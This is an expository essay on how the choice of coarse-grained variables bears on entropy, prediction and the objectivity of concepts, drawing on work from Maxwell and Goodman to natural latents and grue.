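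Shalizi prefers to drop the third assumption and use Boltzmann's entropy, which depends on the size of the block the system is in now. People can do this and still treat probabilities as beliefs. But the size of the block depends on which variables define it, as Jaynes said of the Rochelle salt. Shalizi's argument is a good reason not to equate entropy with everything an observer doesn't know, but it doesn't show that a crystal has only one entropy.

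### What someone can do with a gas

Robertson and Prunkl try to explain this dependence on variables without mentioning ignorance. They start from James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote in 1878 that heat is energy we can't get hold of and direct as we please. He thought the difference between heat and work would mean nothing to a being that could control every molecule. The philosopher Wayne Myrvold calls this view "means-relative". David Wallace similarly treats thermodynamics as a control theory, which describes the changes someone could bring about with a fixed list of operations.

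Suppose Alice has membranes that can separate two gases, and Bob doesn't. As with the argon, only Alice could have got work from the mixing, so only she assigns it an increase in entropy. What her membranes can do is a physical fact that Bob could check, and it doesn't depend on what Alice believes about molecules. This also answers Albert, since the entropy that Alice or Bob assigns doesn't make the gases mix.

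But the available means change with technology, so entropy seems to change with it too. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that a quantity is more objective the less it varies between perspectives, and by that standard entropy is not very objective. Robertson and Prunkl compare entropy with time in special relativity. Observers in relative motion measure different times between the same two events, but they all agree on the time between them in any given reference frame. Similarly, Alice and Bob can agree on the entropy for someone with membranes and for someone without. Robertson and Prunkl conclude that such quantities are less fundamental than others but no less objective.

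The comparison with reference frames is imperfect because Alice's description is finer than Bob's, whereas no reference frame is finer than another. An observer who has the time and distance between two events in one frame can calculate both for any other frame. Alice can work out Bob's description by ignoring the difference between the gases, but Bob can't work out hers from his own measurements.

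Maxwell thought the second law held only because people are clumsy. He imagined a tiny being, now known as Maxwell's demon, that lets fast molecules through a door one way and slow ones the other. One side of the container becomes hot and the other cold, without any work. Robertson and Prunkl point out that experimenters can now manipulate single molecules, yet nobody has built an engine that beats the theoretical limit on efficiency. One proposed explanation is Landauer's principle, that resetting one bit of memory produces at least k ln 2 of entropy. At 300 K this means releasing at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. A demon that has to clear its memory would then gain nothing overall. Many physicists accept the principle, but some philosophers, including John Norton, argue that the proofs aren't general enough.

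The means-relative view explains how a physical quantity can depend on equipment. It doesn't tell a model builder which equipment to consider.

### Detail that makes no difference

Robertson argues instead that a coarse-graining is justified when the discarded detail makes no difference to how the remaining variables change. Robertson calls this autonomy, and it is close to closure. Robertson gives two reasons why imprecise measurement can't provide the justification. First, some groupings match exactly what the instruments can detect, yet the future values of the resulting variables can't be predicted from their present values alone. Second, physicists don't use the resolution of a microscope to derive an equation for diffusion, and they wouldn't change the equation if someone built a better microscope.

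The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is an illustration. It has a grid of cells that are on or off. At each step, a cell that is on stays on only if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off comes on only if exactly three are. One pattern of five cells, called a glider, reappears every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. The cells themselves never move, but someone who knows about gliders can predict that this one will be 100 squares further along after 400 steps, provided nothing gets in its way, without calculating any individual cell.

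Robertson contrasts this with the centre of mass of everyone in Cambridge. This variable also leaves out a great deal, but it is of little use if the only way to predict it is to follow every person and recalculate the average.

Critics of coarse-graining say that it creates the one-way behaviour it is supposed to explain. They argue that the smoothing raises the entropy a little at every step, so the rise is an illusion. Robertson replies that when the discarded detail makes no difference, smoothing once at the end gives the same result as smoothing at every step, so the rise can't come from the repetition. In the spin echo the two calculations disagree, because the discarded correlations between nuclei produce the echo. This is a strength of Robertson's account, since we can use it to tell when a coarse-graining should fail.

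Robertson acknowledges that the account is limited, because the same method run backwards would make entropy rise towards the past. Physicists therefore have to put in the direction of time themselves, and many justify doing so with an assumption about the early universe.

Robertson also accepts that human interests affect which patterns people look for. A creature small enough to handle molecules might not find the second law obvious. But human interests affect biology and economics too, so this isn't a special problem for entropy.

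Autonomy still doesn't select one grouping. In the Game of Life, the cells follow exact rules and so do undisturbed gliders.

### Several time scales, several groupings

One way to choose between levels is to look for processes that run at very different speeds. Suppose a cat lives in a building with two flats, each with two rooms. Each minute it moves to the other room in its flat with probability 0.2 and to each room in the other flat with probability 0.001. The table shows where the cat is likely to be later.

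| Time since the last check | Same room | Other room, same flat | Other flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 79.8% | 20.0% | 0.2% |
| 10 minutes | 49.3% | 48.7% | 2.0% |
| 1 day | 25.1% | 25.1% | 49.8% |

Someone who checks on the cat every minute should record which room it is in. If the checks are ten minutes apart, recording the flat is enough, because the cat is almost equally likely to be in either of the flat's rooms by the next check. If they are a day apart, even the flat is hardly worth recording.

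The two useful groupings are objective, since the cat's habits determine all these figures, but those habits don't determine how often to check. Gaveau and Schulman (2001), in *Coarse grains*, reach the same conclusion about physical systems. They use slow processes to choose blocks objectively, but say that their methods don't lead to a unique choice. The blocks, and therefore the entropy, depend on the time scale of observation.

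### Whether the states we can't distinguish obey the same laws

Gömöri, Gyenis and Hofer-Szabó, in *How macrostates come about?*, develop an idea from the philosophers Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker. Physicists use the word "macrostate" both for a set of microstates that an observer can't tell apart and for a set of microstates that obey the same large-scale law. The two sets could be completely different.

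A law connects an ideal gas's temperature, pressure and volume whether or not anyone measures them. Measuring the temperature, though, requires an instrument whose state depends on it. We can imagine a world with the same gas law in which liquids don't expand when heated, electrical resistance doesn't vary with temperature, and no other process could drive a thermometer. Temperature would still appear in the law, but nobody could measure it. In our world the measurable sets and the lawful sets overlap well enough to be useful, and Gömöri and colleagues agree with Hemmo and Shenker that this is a contingent fact.

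In practice, mercury and alcohol thermometers group the states of a gas in the same way, though this was not guaranteed. Their readings may differ, but each mercury reading corresponds to one alcohol reading, so either can be converted to the other with a table. Gömöri and colleagues explain the match by the temperature of the gas, which both instruments respond to.

Agreement between instruments doesn't by itself show that they respond to the system. Gömöri and colleagues describe two observers whose readings always match although neither depends on the system, as with two displays wired to the same broken sensor. If we know that one instrument responds to the system, a perfect match shows that the other does too.

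### Different amounts of work, the same laws

Even if physics doesn't select one level of precision, its laws might hold at all of them. Rubino, Brukner and Manzano (2026), in *Coarse-Grained Quantum Thermodynamics*, study an observer who can't distinguish energy levels that lie in the same band. This observer gives the whole band a single energy,

$$E = -kT\,\ln\!\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} e^{-\varepsilon_j/kT}\Big),$$

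where the N levels in the band have energies ε_j, and T is the temperature. A band with levels at 0 and kT has an energy of 0.38 kT, a little less than the average of its levels. The observer's energies therefore depend on the temperature as well as on the instrument.

One study compares how much work a precise observer and a coarse one find is wasted when a constant force disturbs a quantum oscillator with 12 energy levels. Wasted work is work beyond the minimum that the change requires. The coarse observer finds at least as much wasted work as the precise one when the force is weak, but less when it is strong. The coarse observer can therefore overestimate or underestimate how irreversible the process is.

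But both find that the average work W is never less than the change in free energy ΔF, which is one form of the second law. They also get the same ΔF, and the same relation between the process and its reverse:

$$\frac{P(W)}{\tilde P(-W)} = e^{(W-\Delta F)/kT}.$$

Here P(W) is the probability that the process uses an amount of work W, and P̃(−W) is the probability that the reversed process gives back the same amount.

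These results require the experimenter to prepare the system again after measuring the energy band, so that every level in the band is equally likely. Rubino and colleagues also examine a gentler version without this step, in which the relations generally fail. They chose the energy formula to make the coarse description consistent with the second law. The work shows that someone with imprecise instruments can have a consistent thermodynamics, but not that every grouping will produce one.

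The coarse observer also misses work that the precise observer could extract. Suppose a system has energy levels at 0, kT, 2kT and 3kT, and the instrument merges the lower two into one band and the upper two into another. If the levels within each band are equally likely and the bands have their equilibrium probabilities, the coarse observer sees a system in equilibrium and can get no work from it. The precise observer sees that the levels within each band are not in equilibrium and can extract up to 0.12 kT, so, like Alice and Bob, the two differ in what they can do with the same system.

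### Variables that two observers can translate

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about when observers who use different groupings are certain to be able to understand each other. A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain the observations but that nobody observes directly.

Suppose a factory makes fair dice and loaded dice, and a loaded die lands on six half the time. Someone rolls one die 1,000 times. Let X₁ be the first 500 rolls and X₂ the last 500. Ana explains the results with a latent variable Λ, whose values are "fair" and "loaded". Wentworth and Lorell give two conditions for such a variable.

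**Mediation** means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known:

$$P(X_1, X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

Ana's variable meets this condition. The first 500 rolls help predict the last 500 only because they show which kind of die it is.

**Redundancy** means that X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂:

$$H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0.$$

Ana's variable comes extremely close. In 500 rolls, a fair die gives about 83 sixes and a loaded one about 250, with standard deviations of about 8 and 11, so either half of the rolls is enough to identify the die almost with certainty.

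A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Suppose Ben has a different model that makes the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and has its own latent variable that satisfies mediation. His variable might be the position of a lead weight inside the die, or the absence of one. By the theorem, Ana can be sure of calculating her variable from Ben's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is a natural latent. In this example, she can work out whether the die is loaded from Ben's variable.

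In the proof, either half of the rolls is enough to determine whether the die is loaded, so the two halves share this information. Ben's variable has to account for everything they share, so it must contain this information too. For the converse, Ben can use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. Ana's variable must then follow from X₁ alone. Ben could also use X₂, so Ana's variable must follow from X₂ alone too. These two requirements are the redundancy condition.

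With only two rolls, one in each part, Ana would lose her guarantee. Ben could use the result of the first roll as his variable, and a single six doesn't show that a die is loaded.

The theorem also works when its conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, flipped in two batches of 1,000. Knowing the flips in one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether heads or tails came up more often in the other, mostly because the coin might be nearly fair. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often.

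They expect the natural latent for a gas at equilibrium to be the temperature, or something equivalent. We can determine it from any reasonably large region of the gas, and once we know it, measuring one region gives us almost no information about distant ones.

The guarantee holds only if the two observers already agree on the observables, their probabilities and how to divide them into X₁ and X₂. The division can completely change the natural latent. Suppose a log records, for each of two rooms on each of two days, whether the sky was clear and whether the heater was on. The sky varies at random from day to day but is the same for both rooms, while each heater was set independently and keeps its setting. If X₁ and X₂ are the records for the two rooms, the natural latent is the sky on each day, but if they are the records for the two days, it is the setting of each heater.

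Many sets of observations have no interesting natural latent. An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity can be calculated from either part of the observations alone and accounts for all the dependence between the two parts.

### Agreement between observers who share instruments

Wentworth and Lorell think natural latents may help explain why different minds often use the same concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already divide up the world much as the adults around them do. Separately trained neural networks also seem to develop similar internal representations.

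Stakenborg (2026), in *An Ontology of Representations*, offers a less ambitious explanation for why neural networks develop similar concepts. Their training data come from people, who photograph and write about objects of roughly human size, and their learning methods favour similar solutions. Two networks may both have a concept of a car because people photograph and describe cars in similar ways. Adding satellite images and medical scans would broaden the data, but people also designed the instruments that produce them and decided where to point them. Stakenborg suggests that a network trained only on simulations of quantum mechanics, or on protein folding, might develop variables with no counterpart in ours.

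This is a reason to doubt that *every* intelligent observer would arrive at our variables. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because observers with different data don't meet its conditions. Stakenborg offers the alien concepts only as possibilities, so the question is still open. The most informative test would compare systems that share as little as possible but have to predict some of the same events.

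Temperature passes a modest version of this test. Thermometers that use the expansion of a liquid, the resistance of a wire or the radiation from a surface rely on different physical processes, but scientists can convert their readings to a single scale. Their agreement is much better evidence for a real property than agreement between two mercury thermometers. However, people designed all of these instruments and calibrate them against each other.

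### Green and grue

Two natural latents for the same observations always give the same blocks, apart from approximation errors. But people who agree completely on the blocks can still disagree about what to expect. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955).

Goodman invented the word "grue", whose meaning depends on a chosen date, such as 1 January 2030. A thing examined before that date is grue if it is green, and anything else is grue if it is blue. "Bleen" swaps green and blue.

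| | First examined before 2030 | Not examined before 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Green | grue | bleen |
| Blue | bleen | grue |

Two people record whether anyone examined a stone before 2030. One also records whether the stone is green or blue, and the other records whether it is grue or bleen. Both schemes sort stones into the same four blocks, so each person can translate the other's records without loss.

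Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first conclusion leads us to expect that emeralds first examined in 2030 will be green, and the second that they will be blue.

Goodman argued that whether a word's definition needs a date depends on which words we start with. He was replying to the objection that "grue" has a date in its definition and "green" doesn't. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green": a green thing is one that is grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise.

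Goodman's answer was that "green" is better "entrenched", meaning that people have used it in many successful predictions. This describes how we choose, but it makes the choice depend on the history of our language and doesn't explain why predictions that use "green" should keep succeeding.

The measurement protocol gives a good practical reason to prefer "green" to "grue". A spectrometer can sort stones into green and blue in a sealed room with no clock, but sorting them into grue and bleen also requires finding out when each stone was first examined. An opponent could still describe the spectrometer in equally strange terms, counting its green signal as one kind before 2030 and another afterwards, and no observation made before 2030 would prove this person wrong.

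### Which forecast is closer to the truth

Goodman's example concerns predictions, and in 1974 the philosopher David Miller found a similar problem with judging how wrong a prediction is. Karl Popper had wanted to say that some false theories are closer to the truth than others, and Pavel Tichý had suggested a way to count their mistakes.

Suppose that today is hot, rainy and windy, and there were two forecasts.

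| | Hot? | Rainy? | Windy? | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual weather | yes | yes | yes | |
| First forecast | no | yes | yes | 1 |
| Second forecast | no | no | no | 3 |

The first forecast seems much better. Miller then called the weather "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still.

| | Hot? | Minnesotan? | Arizonan? | Mistakes |
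|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual weather | yes | yes | yes | |
| First forecast | no | no | no | 3 |
| Second forecast | no | yes | yes | 1 |

Now the second forecast seems better. Yet both sets of variables divide the weather into the same eight blocks, and you can calculate either set from the other. A similar problem arose with the cube, where spreading belief evenly over its side length gave a different probability for the same event than spreading it evenly over its volume.

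Choosing a target solves Miller's problem, at least for practical purposes. Suppose a cyclist minds rain and wind but doesn't care about the temperature. The first forecast tells the cyclist what to wear, and the second gets them soaked, whatever words the forecasters use. Once the builder has scored how bad each combination of forecast and actual weather would be, translating the forecast doesn't change its score. A target doesn't help someone who wants to know which of two theories is closer to the truth but has no use for either in mind.

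### Natural properties

David Lewis thought that some properties are objectively more natural than others. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he accepted that any collection of things, however arbitrary, corresponds to a property, but argued that only a small minority of properties are "perfectly natural". The mass and charge of particles are likely examples. Things that share a perfectly natural property really resemble each other, and the fundamental laws are simple when stated in terms of such properties. Other properties are more natural the more simply they can be defined in terms of the perfectly natural ones.

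If Lewis is right, "green" is better than "grue" because it has a simpler definition, and counting mistakes about heat, rain and wind is better than counting mistakes about Minnesotan weather. Both preferences would be correct whatever language people spoke.

It is unclear how anyone could know which properties are natural. Lewis looked to physics for the list. But physicists prefer simple theories, and how simple a theory looks depends on the vocabulary used to state it. A physicist brought up on grue-like words might prefer different theories that fit the same data. Lewis's defenders can accept this, because the view is meant to explain what makes a choice of properties correct, not to provide a test. It therefore gives a model builder little help in finding out which choice is correct.

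The ranking is also weakest for the variables model builders most need to compare. A definition of "green" in terms of mass and charge would have to cover light, surfaces and perhaps human eyes, and adding a date would make it only slightly longer. Nobody can say whether the old El Niño index or the new one has the simpler definition in terms of particles. Even if someone could, a rainfall forecaster would still choose the index that predicts rainfall better.

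Woodward's criteria for choosing variables are based on what people can measure and change, and on whether the effects are stable, so they don't need the ranking. They work well for comparing the two El Niño indices, or LDL with total cholesterol. They are less effective against "grue", because we have to know already which changes are real in order to apply them. Suppose a miner digs up a green emerald in 2029 instead of 2031. We would say that the date of discovery has changed and the stone is the same, but a speaker of the other language would say that the miner has turned a bleen stone into a grue one.
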